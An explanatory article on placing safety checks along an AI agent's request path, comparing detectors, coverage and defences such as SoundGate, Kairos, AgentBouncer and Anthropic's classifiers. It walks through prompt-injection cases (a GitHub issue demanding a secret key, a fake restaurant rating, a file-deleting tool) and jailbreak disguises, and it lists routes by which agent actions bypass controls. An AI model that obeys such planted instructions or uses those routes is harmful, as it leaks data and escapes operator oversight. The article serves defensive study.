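# Where to place safety checks in an AI system's request path, and when one stage needs several detectors

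## What is a request path, and what does a safety check on it do?

A request path is the sequence of steps an AI system takes from receiving a request to delivering its reply, including fetching documents and calling tools. A safety check is a component on that path that examines what passes through and can stop, alter or report it. Some checks look for users who want help with something dangerous, while others look for text that an outsider has planted in a document or web page, hoping the model will obey it. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge current training methods too fragile to be enough. They describe detectors that Google DeepMind developed to screen requests to its Gemini models.

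### One request from end to end

Suppose an office assistant can search a mailbox, read files and send email. A user asks it to find the latest invoice from a supplier, compare it with the contract, and write to accounts if the amounts differ. The assistant is an agent, a language model connected to ordinary software that lets it carry out a series of actions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something in the outside world. The assistant uses retrieval tools to find and read the invoice and contract, and an execution tool to send the email if the amounts differ.

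The first stage is the prompt, which is the user's message. A check here runs before the model does any work. In the generation stage, the model produces text a word or part of a word at a time. Its first output is a structured request to run the mailbox search, which the software around the model has to read and carry out. The tool-call stage is the gap between that request and its execution. In *Guardrails in Agent Studio*, a manual page for the data company Cloudera's agent-building product, the tool-call check runs in this gap.

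The search returns the invoice, which is added to the model's input as a tool result. Someone outside the company wrote that invoice. Kim and colleagues call it indirect prompt injection when an outsider hides instructions in material that an agent will later read, and such material enters at this stage. Some assistants fetch documents before the model's first run and add them beside the prompt. This retrieved content belongs to the same stage.

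The path now loops, and the model runs three more times. The second run produces a tool call to fetch the contract, the third produces a tool call to send the email, and the fourth produces a closing message to the user. The reply stage comes after that last generation ends and before the message reaches the user's screen. By then the request has involved one prompt, four generations, three tool calls, three tool results and one reply, so a check could have run in twelve places, compared with three in a plain chat exchange. In review after delivery, a person or a program goes through the log of the request. Review can find a harmful exchange that the earlier checks missed, but only after the user has the reply and accounts has the email.

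Products divide the request path differently and rarely use the same names for its parts. Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, allows checks at four points, but the two that concern tools are in preview and available only for agents. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes five kinds of "rail" in the NeMo Guardrails library. One of them, the dialog rail, steers a conversation across turns, so it doesn't belong to a single stage. Cloudera's *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence* gives a fixed order of nine checks, five before the model runs and four after.

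| Stage | In the invoice example | Microsoft | NVIDIA | Cloudera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user's message | User input | Input rails | Content filter, personal-data masking, custom checks, Input Judge |
| Retrieved content or tool result | Invoice, contract, confirmation of sending | Tool response | Retrieval rails, execution rails | Tool Result Judge |
| Generation | The model's text as it appears | – | – | – |
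| Tool call | Search, read, send | Tool call | Execution rails | Tool Call Judge |
| Reply | Closing message to the user | Output | Output rails | Personal-data masking, custom checks, Output Judge |
| Review after delivery | The stored log | – | – | – |

None of these lists has a separate entry for a check that runs while the model is still writing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. This detector reads the prompt together with the answer, which it receives in batches as the model produces it. Microsoft has a separate product, Purview, that audits prompt and response data after delivery.

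Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the documentation of a software library for building agents, lists five possible outcomes of a check: allow, block, redact, retry and, for tool calls alone, defer for approval. In the invoice case, a check on the tool result might redact a bank account number, and a check on the email call might hold the message until an employee approves it. When a check blocks a call inside the loop, the model receives notice of the failure and continues. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) gives the example of an agent that, under an attacker's influence, tries to read a protected system file. The refusal reads "permission denied" rather than "file not found", so the agent can infer that the file exists and put that fact in an outgoing email.

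### Four kinds of detector

A detector is the component that does the judging. The simplest kind is a rule, a fixed test written by a programmer, such as a list of forbidden words or a pattern that matches credit-card numbers. Rules give an answer immediately, but they catch only what the programmer specified. Cloudera runs its keyword and pattern rules first.

A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to tell harmful text from harmless text. It can itself be a language model. For example, Cunningham and colleagues made one by further training Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model, on synthetic examples about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

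An activation probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the main model's internal states instead of the text. The main model computes those states anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe's own.

An LLM judge is a language model that receives written instructions and some content or a proposed action, then returns a verdict. A developer can change its policy by rewriting the instructions, without retraining the model. But judges are expensive to run, and Kramár and colleagues note that checking all traffic with a judge about as capable as the model being checked could double the cost of the service.

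### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Classifiers and probes usually return a score, a number that rises with the estimated chance that the content is harmful. The operator chooses a threshold, τ, and the detector flags any case that scores above τ and passes the rest. A rule usually returns only a match or no match, and the LLM judges that Kramár and colleagues tested also returned a decision without a score.

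Two rates measure how good the detector's decisions are. The miss rate, which many papers call the false-negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that the detector lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold τ catches more attacks but also interrupts more innocent users. Improving both rates at once requires a better detector or one with more information.

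Developers balance false alarms against missed detections in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues first chose a false-alarm rate, setting thresholds so that their classifiers refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They then measured how hard it was for attackers to get through. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the two error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over traffic unrelated to cyberattacks. Microsoft gives its customers a coarser choice of Low, Medium or High, where Low flags everything of low severity and above and High flags only the most severe content. Microsoft labels Low the "least restrictive" setting, although it flags the most, so an operator would do well to test the settings on sample content first.

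Both rates depend on the mix of cases as well as on the detector. Kramár and colleagues measured false positives separately on unrelated requests, harmless requests that are hard to tell from attacks, multi-turn conversations and very long inputs. Harmless requests that resemble attacks matter a great deal in cybersecurity, because a defender's question about a vulnerability can read almost the same as an attacker's.

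### Why most alarms can be false

The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful. As an invented example, suppose an assistant handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. Its detector has a miss rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The detector catches 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges, but it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The operator gets about 1,090 alarms a day, and only 90 of them, about 8%, are correct.

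In general, with base rate b, miss rate m and false-positive rate f, the share of alarms that are right is

b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

Lowering the miss rate barely changes the share of alarms that are correct. A detector that missed nothing would raise 100 true alarms and the same 1,000 false ones, so 9% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, raises the share to about 47%. Running the original detector on traffic where harm is ten times as common has the same effect, provided its error rates stay the same.

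Whether 8% is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system refuses whenever there is an alarm, it refuses one harmless exchange in a thousand. If a human reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, a day's alarms take about 91 hours to review. If an alarm instead triggers a second detector that uses more compute, that detector runs on only 1,090 of every million exchanges, which adds little to the total compute.

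Low base rates also limit what an operator can learn from live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues tested their final system in a shadow deployment, where it ran on real traffic and recorded verdicts that did not affect users. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic, while an earlier Anthropic system had refused 0.38%. When harm is very rare, the flag rate is close to the false-positive rate; in the example above, the two are 0.109% and 0.1%. An operator can learn almost nothing about misses from the flag rate, because the ten harmful exchanges that got through in that example look like other unflagged traffic. To estimate misses, developers have to attack their own system, which is called red-teaming, and Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of it.

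### The reference monitor

The idea of a single checkpoint that everything must pass through is much older than language models. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's plan for doing this safely. The panel was concerned about attacks by legitimate users with the right to run programs, which keeping outsiders off the machine would not prevent. It proposed building on the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do.

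Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can alter it can also disable it. The system must always invoke it, because any programs that run without it become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. Finally, it must be small enough that its builders can show their analysis and tests are complete, since otherwise nobody knows whether it works in every case.

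The HIS 635, a current machine running the GCOS III operating system, failed this standard on every count. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system mostly ran with that confinement suspended, even while it handled input and output for a user, so the check was not always in force. Treating the operating system itself as the mechanism did not help, because penetration teams had already broken into it and, with its supporting software, it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to verify.

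A chokepoint applies the same idea to a request path. It is a stage that all the traffic of concern must pass through. Ordinary engineering can largely meet two of Anderson's requirements. An operator can send every tool call through one piece of software, though an action that takes another route escapes the check however good the detector is. The operator can also keep that software and the detector's learned parameters out of reach of users and the agent. This protection is less complete for an LLM judge, because the judge has to read the attacker's text, which may contain instructions.

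A learned detector cannot meet the demand for complete verification, even when it is small. A simple probe has one weight for each number it reads, plus a constant, which makes it far smaller than GCOS III. But the numbers it reads are the internal states of a large language model, and its weights were learned from training examples, so there is no specification to check it against. Nor can anyone test it on every text that a user might write. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Their new designs largely fixed that problem but did little against attackers who adapt to the detector.

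Red-teaming does not close the gap. Anderson had already remarked that when hired attackers fail to break into a system, its security is still unknown. Cunningham and colleagues saw this with an intermediate version of their system. Bounty testers sent it 569,000 queries without finding a single method that got answers to all the test questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Experts outside the bounty program did find universal attacks, using automated tools and much effort.

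One solution is to keep learned components out of the final decision. Chinaei proposes an Agentic Reference Monitor that checks every tool call and every tool result, records where each piece of data came from, and uses explicit rules to decide what to allow. Data takes on the trust level of its least trusted source, so if the address on the email to accounts came from the supplier's invoice, a rule can stop the email. The monitor blocked all three attacks that Chinaei tried and made each decision in less than a millisecond, but three attacks are too few to justify much confidence. The method also suits tool calls far better than prose, because a rule can compare an email address with a list of permitted ones, but no short rule can distinguish a dangerous chemistry answer from help with homework.

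To check prose, then, operators must rely on learned detectors, which will miss cases that nobody can list in advance. They must decide which stage to check and how many detectors to run there. The stage should be one that the traffic of concern has to pass through, where the detector has enough information to judge and there is still time to act. Each added detector brings overhead and false alarms of its own, and it may miss the same cases as the detector already there.

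## Which traffic passes each point where a check can sit?

A detector can only catch harmful traffic that reaches it. Coverage is the share of the risky traffic that crosses the point where a check sits, and the miss rate applies to that share alone. With coverage c and miss rate m, the share of all harmful traffic that the check catches is

c(1 − m)

Suppose one detector misses only 5% of the harmful cases it examines, but sits where 60% of all harmful cases pass through. It catches 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% of them. A second detector misses 30% but sits where all harmful cases pass through, so it catches 70%. To match the second, the first would need to examine about 74% of harmful cases. Improving its accuracy would not be enough, because even with no misses it would catch only 60%.

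This loss is easy to overlook. Testing the first detector by feeding cases straight into it gives a miss rate of 5%, but in service 43% of harmful cases get through. Coverage can also fall after deployment, because attackers who learn that one route has no check can move to it. If half of the harmful traffic that used to cross the first detector goes elsewhere, coverage drops to 30% and the share caught to 28.5%, even though the detector is unchanged.

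### Fifteen paths and eight placements

In a plain chat product, every request arrives as a prompt and produces a reply, so a check at either stage covers all the traffic. Agents are harder to cover because they can act without making a tool call that passes through the check. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) list 15 paths from an agent's harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its requests, to an effect in the world. The paths include calls to tool servers on the web or on the same machine, programs that the harness starts, direct network connections, and work handed to another agent. The researchers compiled the list from routes they found in real agent software, in discussion with two AI models, so it may be incomplete.

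They then worked out what happens on each path under eight placements, from no control to a control in the operating system's kernel. The kernel is the core program that other programs must go through to open a file, start a program or use the network. Several placements involve a gateway, a separate program that relays calls between the harness and its tool servers.

Each path has one of three outcomes. An action is "checked" if it passes a point where the control makes a decision, "bypassed" if it takes effect without passing one, and "prevented" if something other than the control's policy blocks the route, such as a network rule that forbids all direct connections. On some paths, the outcome depends on how the operator has connected the parts.

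| Placement | Checked | Prevented | Depends on set-up | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for web tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same, with direct network connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Permission system plus gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
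| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A gateway checks only the tool calls that the operator routes through it. Putting one in front of a harness that already has a permission system adds information about each call but no new paths. Five kinds of action escape every placement below the kernel:

- operations that the harness's own process carries out directly
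- traffic that passes through a go-between on the same machine
- jobs handed to a scheduler
- background processes that outlive the call that started them
- requests that a tool server sends back to the agent

Even a kernel-level control catches the scheduled jobs only if it monitors the operations they eventually perform.

These counts do not measure how much of the risk a check covers, because some paths carry more risky actions than others. An assistant that can only call a few web tools may send all its risky actions along the single path that a gateway checks, while a coding agent that can run any program may send most of them along paths the gateway does not check. The table is of little use for a particular agent until the operator knows which paths that agent can use.

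Toyoda and colleagues tested what deployed controls examine by running a fixed set of actions and comparing the control's log of its decisions with a separate monitoring program's record of kernel activity. If the kernel record showed an action taking effect and the control's log held no decision about it, they counted it as a bypass. If the log recorded a denial, they confirmed that the action had left no trace in the kernel record. The harness replayed the same actions each time, without a language model. Before each measurement, they sent an action that the policy prohibited and started only once the control refused it, so that they wouldn't mistake a control that was still starting up for one that agents could bypass.

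The workload's 15 actions covered only four of the 15 paths: web tool calls, local tool calls, direct operations by the harness process and direct network connections. Toyoda and colleagues derived the rest of the table by analysing the designs. On the four tested paths, the gateway and in-harness results matched the analysis. A gateway combined with the harness's permission system checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which wrote files, started programs, opened network connections or accessed credentials.

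ActPlane, the kernel-level control in the test, checked seven of the 15 actions and missed eight, including all seven tool calls. This is less coverage than the table suggests, because the table's 13 paths are those a control in the kernel could monitor, while a real product monitors only the operations its developers have attached it to. ActPlane did check seven of the eight actions that the gateway and permission system missed, so adding it to them would have brought the total checked to 14 of 15, based on these separate runs. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different layers in this way.

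A second reason for the combination is that a kernel-level control receives file paths and network addresses but no payload content, and it cannot identify which tool or session an operation belongs to. It also picks up activity from programs unrelated to the agent. Coverage doesn't measure what a check can infer from such limited information or whether it decides correctly, since "checked" means only that an action crossed the control. guardscope therefore helps an operator estimate c, but the operator needs other tests for m.

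### Three ways to make the crossing compulsory

One of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor was that the system always invoke it. Three designs from 2026 are meant to meet this requirement for agents, at different levels of the machine.

The highest of the three levels is the agent framework, the library that developers use to build an agent. Many frameworks include an approval step that pauses the agent before a sensitive action. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks and found the same gap in all five that have this step. When an agent works on several branches at once, the step pauses only the branch that needs approval, and actions in other branches go ahead. For example, another branch may have already sent an email by the time the user clicks "reject".

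Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a program separate from the framework. Developers wrap the single point where the framework invokes tools. The wrapper submits each action to SoundGate and carries it out only after SoundGate releases it. SoundGate holds any action that needs approval and keeps refusing any action that a human has rejected. It also refuses repeats of released actions and late actions from a run that the user has cancelled. Other branches can keep reading and computing while one action waits.

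*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) instead checks traffic where it crosses the edge of the machine. The whole agent runs inside a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A shared working folder, a terminal for the user, and a network proxy, which relays and inspects traffic, connect it to the outside. Tool calls and scripts that the agent wrote itself therefore reach Kairos as the same kinds of file and network operation.

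Kairos releases an effect if the values that control it, such as the recipient's address, come from a trusted source and the data is allowed to go to that destination. It refuses whatever an explicit rule forbids and defers the rest. Deferred file changes go into a copy that only the agent can use, and deferred requests wait at the proxy while the agent continues with a placeholder answer. An LLM judge or a human later commits or discards the deferred effects. If the agent needs the actual answer to a request, for example to read a web page, the judge has to decide before the request leaves.

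The delay gives the judge more evidence. Suppose a set-up guide tells a coding agent to install a small script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its work. Many legitimate guides do the same, so the installation alone is weak evidence of an attack. If the script later runs and tries to send out a private key, the policy blocks that request, and the judge can discard the script before it reaches the user's real files.

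*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) checks system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. The kernel holds calls that involve files, programs, processes or the network until AgentBouncer returns a verdict. A list of 60 pre-approved patterns settles most calls, and a cache reuses verdicts from earlier in the task. An LLM judge decides the rest based on whether the call is safe and whether the task needs it. A network proxy supplies the address and content of web requests, which a system call alone would not reveal.

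One attack used to test AgentBouncer involves a tool that claims to validate a software patch. The tool does validate the patch, but it also silently deletes a system file that holds password data. The tool call and its result look ordinary, so a check on either would miss the deletion. AgentBouncer blocks the deletion, and the agent still finishes its task.

| | SoundGate | Kairos | AgentBouncer |
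|---|---|---|---|
| Where actions cross | The framework's tool-invocation point | The edge of a virtual machine | The system-call interface |
| Test | 1,200 runs on tasks chosen to trigger the gap | 629 prompt-injection cases | 340 attacks on a coding agent |
| Harmful outcome without it | 215 runs (18%) | 47.0% | 99.41% |
| Harmful outcome with it | 0 runs | 2.7% | 10.59% |
| Effect on ordinary work | No legitimate writes refused | 85.1% of tasks completed, against 82.7% without it | 72.94% of tasks completed, against 71.47% without it |
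| Added delay | About 1 ms per write | About 1.9 ms per file operation and 1.15 ms per network request, before any judge calls | 47 seconds per task (79%) |
| Added model cost | None | 17.7% more tokens on ordinary tasks | $0.0036 per task (38%) |

The rows do not rank the three designs, because the tests measured different things. SoundGate makes a human's decision binding but does not detect harm, and the zero in its column means that no action was carried out during a pause. The 215 failures without SoundGate came from three tasks that Khan picked because they encourage models to act in parallel, and the rate varied from none of 300 runs for a DeepSeek model to 133 of 300 for GPT-4o. Whenever a model produced a plan with parallel actions, the framework carried out the action during the pause. On a benchmark that Khan had not written, models mostly made their changes one at a time, so this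 failure may be rare in everyday use, but attackers can make it more common. When a malicious instruction was planted in a support ticket, GPT-4o produced the dangerous plan in 95 of 100 runs, and SoundGate still held the refund that the attacker wanted.

Khan's result depends on every tool having the wrapper. If a developer forgets to wrap one, its actions go through unexamined and without warning. Khan therefore has the kernel restrict the tools' network access so that they can connect only to SoundGate. An unwrapped tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to connect to anything else. Actions that don't use the network, such as writing to shared files, need further kernel restrictions, which Khan also built and tested.

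Kairos has stronger coverage by design, but its headline result of 2.7% does not test that coverage. The AgentDojo benchmark simulates its tools in memory, so there was no virtual machine for an attack to cross. Hempel and colleagues instead wrote an adapter that passed each simulated tool call to Kairos with the tool's name and arguments, which the real boundary does not supply. The 2.7% therefore shows how well the policy and judge decide when every action reaches them with this information. They measured the delays on the real file and network channels. When they let an attacker rewrite its instructions over six rounds, with a weaker model as the agent, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, against 52.4% without a defence. The coverage claim assumes that the virtual machine has no other way out. Kairos also deliberately leaves open the text of the agent's reply to the user and the connection to the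 model provider.

Joos and Pradel come closest to measuring coverage and detection together. They ran attacks in real containers (isolated environments with their own files) and hid many of them inside tools, scripts or test suites. Drift, a defence that compares tool calls with a plan, let 83.53% of the attacks succeed. AgentSentinel, which monitors system events but reacts only after they happen, let 33.82% succeed. In 24 cases, it killed the malicious process only after the full damage was done. Most of the 36 attacks that got past AgentBouncer did pass through the point it checks. Their steps did not look clearly harmful, such as reading a file that might be sensitive, so they count as misses by the detector rather than gaps in coverage.

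Checking at such a low level, AgentBouncer made an average of 28,167 decisions per task, of which the judge handled 7.8. Joos and Pradel estimate that sending them all to the judge would take about 25.5 hours and cost $13 per task. Without the judge, AgentBouncer's rules stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 8.24% of its ordinary tasks. Kairos without deferral or a judge completed 42.7%, with no measurable gain in security. Even when every action must cross one point, the operator needs a good detector there, or the check will stop too much legitimate work.

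### The provider's servers or the application

A company that provides a model faces the same choice on a larger scale. It can place a check in the serving layer, the servers that run the model, or in one application built on top, such as a chat website or a coding tool. Every product that uses the model sends its requests through the serving layer, so a check there can cover all of these products, including ones the company launches later. A check in the chat website covers only that website and misses requests that customers send to the same model through a programming interface.

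A check in the serving layer also misses some activity when customers run the tools. The provider's servers handle the model's tool call and the result the customer's software returns, but the tool runs on the customer's machine. In the patch-validation attack, a check at the provider would have received an ordinary call and result. An application developer may also use models from several providers, each with different checks, and only a check in the application itself can cover all the application's traffic. So a provider worried about misuse of its model should check in the serving layer, while a developer worried about what an agent does to company files needs a check close to those files.

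Even the provider's own check covers only the interfaces where the provider runs it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives an example from an Anthropic risk report. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms, where contractors chat with the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

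Coverage was zero for those exchanges, whatever the classifiers' miss rate. The number of exchanges does not show how much harm resulted without the base rate of harmful exchanges. But the episode shows how long a gap can last when nobody compares the traffic with the checks. Other systems could easily use Toyoda and colleagues' method, which counts the exchanges that the model served and the verdicts that the classifier recorded for each interface. An interface with millions of exchanges and no verdicts should be immediately obvious.

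### Customers with an exemption

Providers also deliberately leave some traffic unchecked. In a 2025 description of its safeguards, Anthropic said it used real-time classifiers to block uses of concern, but let some users access models whose output those classifiers did not restrict. It now has a Cyber Verification Program for security work. Its help page on real-time cyber safeguards lists three kinds of access: Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Customers who use Claude through a third-party platform can apply for the first two but not for Specialized Access, so the access a customer can get depends partly on the interface.

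Defenders and attackers ask similar questions, so a classifier strict enough to stop attackers will also interrupt many defenders. This is a good reason to treat such customers differently, since vetting them provides information that the text of a request does not contain.

How much coverage a classifier loses depends on how much harmful traffic comes from the exempt accounts. Suppose a provider exempts 2% of its traffic. If harmful traffic is spread evenly, coverage falls by two percentage points. If the vetting works, coverage barely falls. If attackers take over an approved account, it could fall by much more than two points.

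Anthropic's conditions limit that risk. Its usage policy still applies in full, and it can review, narrow or withdraw a grant. According to another version of the help page, approval by default covers only security work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. An organisation needs separate approval to do security work for its customers or build a product for them. Without that restriction, an approved company could offer the public a product that runs on its exempt access, and every user would share the exemption without being vetted.

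## What can a check see, and still prevent, at each stage?

Coverage decides whether a harmful case reaches a detector. The detector must then recognise the case from its view, the information it has when it decides, while there is still harm to prevent. Later checks have more information but can prevent less. A check on the prompt runs before the system has done anything, but it has little information. A check on the finished reply can use the record of everything that led up to it, but by then an agent may have already sent an email or deleted a file.

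### The prompt

A prompt check reads the user's message, usually with the earlier turns of the conversation. If it blocks the request, the model never runs or calls any tools, so there is nothing to undo.

Checks at this stage are limited because a prompt may not reveal what the user wants, and sometimes the user is hiding it. Cunningham and colleagues describe "reconstruction attacks", in which an attacker breaks a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, scatters them through a longer text and has the model put them back together. A prompt detector receives every piece, but it would have to reassemble them to find the request.

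When a check reads the user's prompt to an agent, the harmful instruction may not have arrived yet. Matsuzaki's *Securing AI agents*, an article from the monitoring company Datadog, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise an issue, a report posted on the code-hosting site GitHub. The issue contains an instruction to fetch a secret key and include it in the reply. Datadog's own product, which checked the run at each stage, passed the user's request and the call that fetched the issue. It then flagged the issue's text, the call for the key, the key itself and the final answer. The first two verdicts were correct because the user had asked for nothing wrong, so even a perfect prompt detector would have let this attack begin.

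### The output, read together with the prompt

In a chat product, the harm is usually in the text the model writes, so the output is better evidence than the prompt. But the output can be misleading on its own. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes attackers who had the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". The resulting instructions look harmless to a detector that has not read the prompt that set up the code.

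Cunningham and colleagues point out that a detector can interpret many disguises without seeing the prompt, including standard ways of encoding text. Disguises also tend to make the model's answers worse. The researchers tested two attacks that split up the request and disguised the output, using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without the disguises, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. The gap between the two attacks worried them because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less. Neither attack used a code that only the prompt explains, so the figures do not show how much such a code would reduce accuracy.

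Anthropic used a single detector, the exchange classifier, to check both the prompt and the reply. It first scores the prompt alone, like an ordinary prompt check. As the model writes, the classifier scores each new batch of text together with the prompt and the reply so far, and the system can stop the reply as soon as a score is too high. Rereading the whole conversation for every batch would be slow, so the server stores the classifier's intermediate results for the text it has already processed.

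The exchange classifier also helps against reconstruction attacks, which scatter a request through the prompt. The model often has to reassemble the request before answering it, and the reassembled text tends to look like the ciphers the classifier learned to block. A request that was hard to detect in the prompt can therefore become obvious a few lines into the reply.

### Anthropic's comparison

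Cunningham and colleagues compared an older system, which had one classifier for the prompt and another that read only the output, with a newer one that had a single exchange classifier. They set both to the same refusal rate on WildChat, then paid people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method of attack that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight. It worked on a question if the answer met at least half as many points on a marking scheme as an unguarded model's answer.

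The testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, so the older system's rate was about 2.1 times as high. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and the testers reported spending an average of 27 hours to find each of them. One of the two found in the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. The exchange classifier refused 0.038% of queries in Anthropic's production traffic, compared with 0.073% for the older system, but it needed 50% more computing power.

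The direction of this result is plausible, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Two is a small count, and the older system received three times as many queries. If every query were equally likely to expose a vulnerability in either system, a split of the 15 vulnerabilities at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still occur about a quarter of the time.

The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the older one and Claude Opus 4 for the newer. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because earlier work at Anthropic had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. A more serious problem is that the older system's output classifier was a smaller model than its replacement, which is also why the new system uses more compute. The replacement was more capable and also had more context, and the experiment cannot separate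 the two effects. Special training does not explain the improvement, though, because the researchers used their standard prompt classifier, unchanged, as the exchange classifier.

### How an activation probe reaches a verdict in mid-reply

An exchange classifier is a second language model that reads the conversation alongside the first. An activation probe uses the main model's internal states instead, which give it similar information without a second language model having to read the conversation. When the main model produces a token (a word or part of a word), those states already depend on the prompt, any documents in its input and the reply so far. Only whoever runs the model can install a probe, because customers who use a model through a programming interface normally receive only text.

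Cunningham and colleagues' probe works in three steps. The first is a linear score for each token. Call the list of numbers in the model's internal states at token t hₜ. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

zₜ = w · hₜ + k

A score of zero corresponds to a 50% chance that the exchange is harmful, and higher scores to higher chances.

The second step is smoothing. One odd token can produce a high score in an innocent reply, so during training the probe averages the latest 16 scores:

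sₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose 15 tokens score −2 and one scores +20. The average is about −0.6, so the spike alone does not push it above zero. If the reply turns harmful and every new token scores +3, the average passes zero after seven of them. Smoothing therefore delays detection slightly but reduces false alarms. On live traffic, Cunningham and colleagues use a running average in which older scores fade, because the server then stores only one number between tokens.

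The third step, the weighted loss, applies only in training. The loss is the penalty that training reduces. It is weighted because the training data has one label for each whole exchange, but the probe must score every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one later turns harmful. If every token counted equally, the harmful exchange would push the probe to score that paragraph as harmful, and the other would push it toward harmless. The probe would end up scoring the paragraph at 50%, although it is harmless in both exchanges.

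To avoid this, the training gives each token a share of the total penalty that grows steeply with its smoothed score:

share of token t = exp(sₜ) / Σ exp(sᵤ), with the sum running over all the tokens u in the exchange

For example, a harmful exchange might have 300 harmless tokens with a smoothed score of −4, followed by 50 harmful ones at +4. The harmless tokens would carry 86% of the penalty if the shares were equal, but they carry only 0.2% with these shares. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with little penalty, as long as it gives a high score once the harm appears. The same rule penalizes false alarms heavily, because if the probe gives a few tokens of a harmless exchange a high score, those tokens carry most of the penalty. This is appropriate because a single flag is enough to end the reply in deployment.

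The probe can therefore give a low score early in a reply and a high one later, and each score covers only the text so far. A probe trained to score completed exchanges would not give reliable scores halfway through a reply.

Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, almost as few as with a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. It performed worse without either the smoothing or the weighted loss, and worst without both. Anthropic argues that internal states are harder for attackers to manipulate than output text, but the probes Kramár and colleagues built did little against attackers who adapted to them.

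The 1.4% may be too low, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. They counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even in the last sentence. If the product displays text as the model writes it, the user has already read everything before the flag. An unfinished answer may be useless to someone who needs every step of a procedure, but someone who wanted one fact from the first line already has it. The product can avoid this by holding back each batch of text until the probe has scored it, which adds some delay.

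### Tool results, before the model reads them

A check on tool results reads what a tool has returned. It can also use the user's request, the run so far and any information the system has about who wrote the content. The tool has already run, so the check cannot take back a search query that contained private data or restore a file that the tool deleted. But the model hasn't read the result yet, so the check can still prevent anything the content would have led the model to do.

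Some content does harm while the model is processing it. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of checks from Oracle for systems with one or more agents. In one test run, a document retrieved for a simple factual question contained an instruction to solve an unrelated mathematical exercise first. Such attacks are meant to waste the model's computation. A check on the reply might notice a stray answer to the exercise, but the computation would already have been used. MAS-Guard's check on tool results blocked the document before the model received it. Attacks of this kind succeeded in 34.5% of cases against an unguarded agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and in none with MAS-Guard.

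*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) compares this stage directly with the tool call. In its main example, an agent has to order noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. The best restaurant is rated 4.5 and the attacker's is rated 3.9. The attacker can edit only the descriptive tags on their own listing. If they add an instruction to order from their restaurant, a reviewer of tool calls can spot that the order came from that instruction and refuse it. If they instead write that the platform has updated their rating to 4.9, the agent believes it and orders from them. The reviewer then approves the order because it matches the user's request and a record that contains the false rating.

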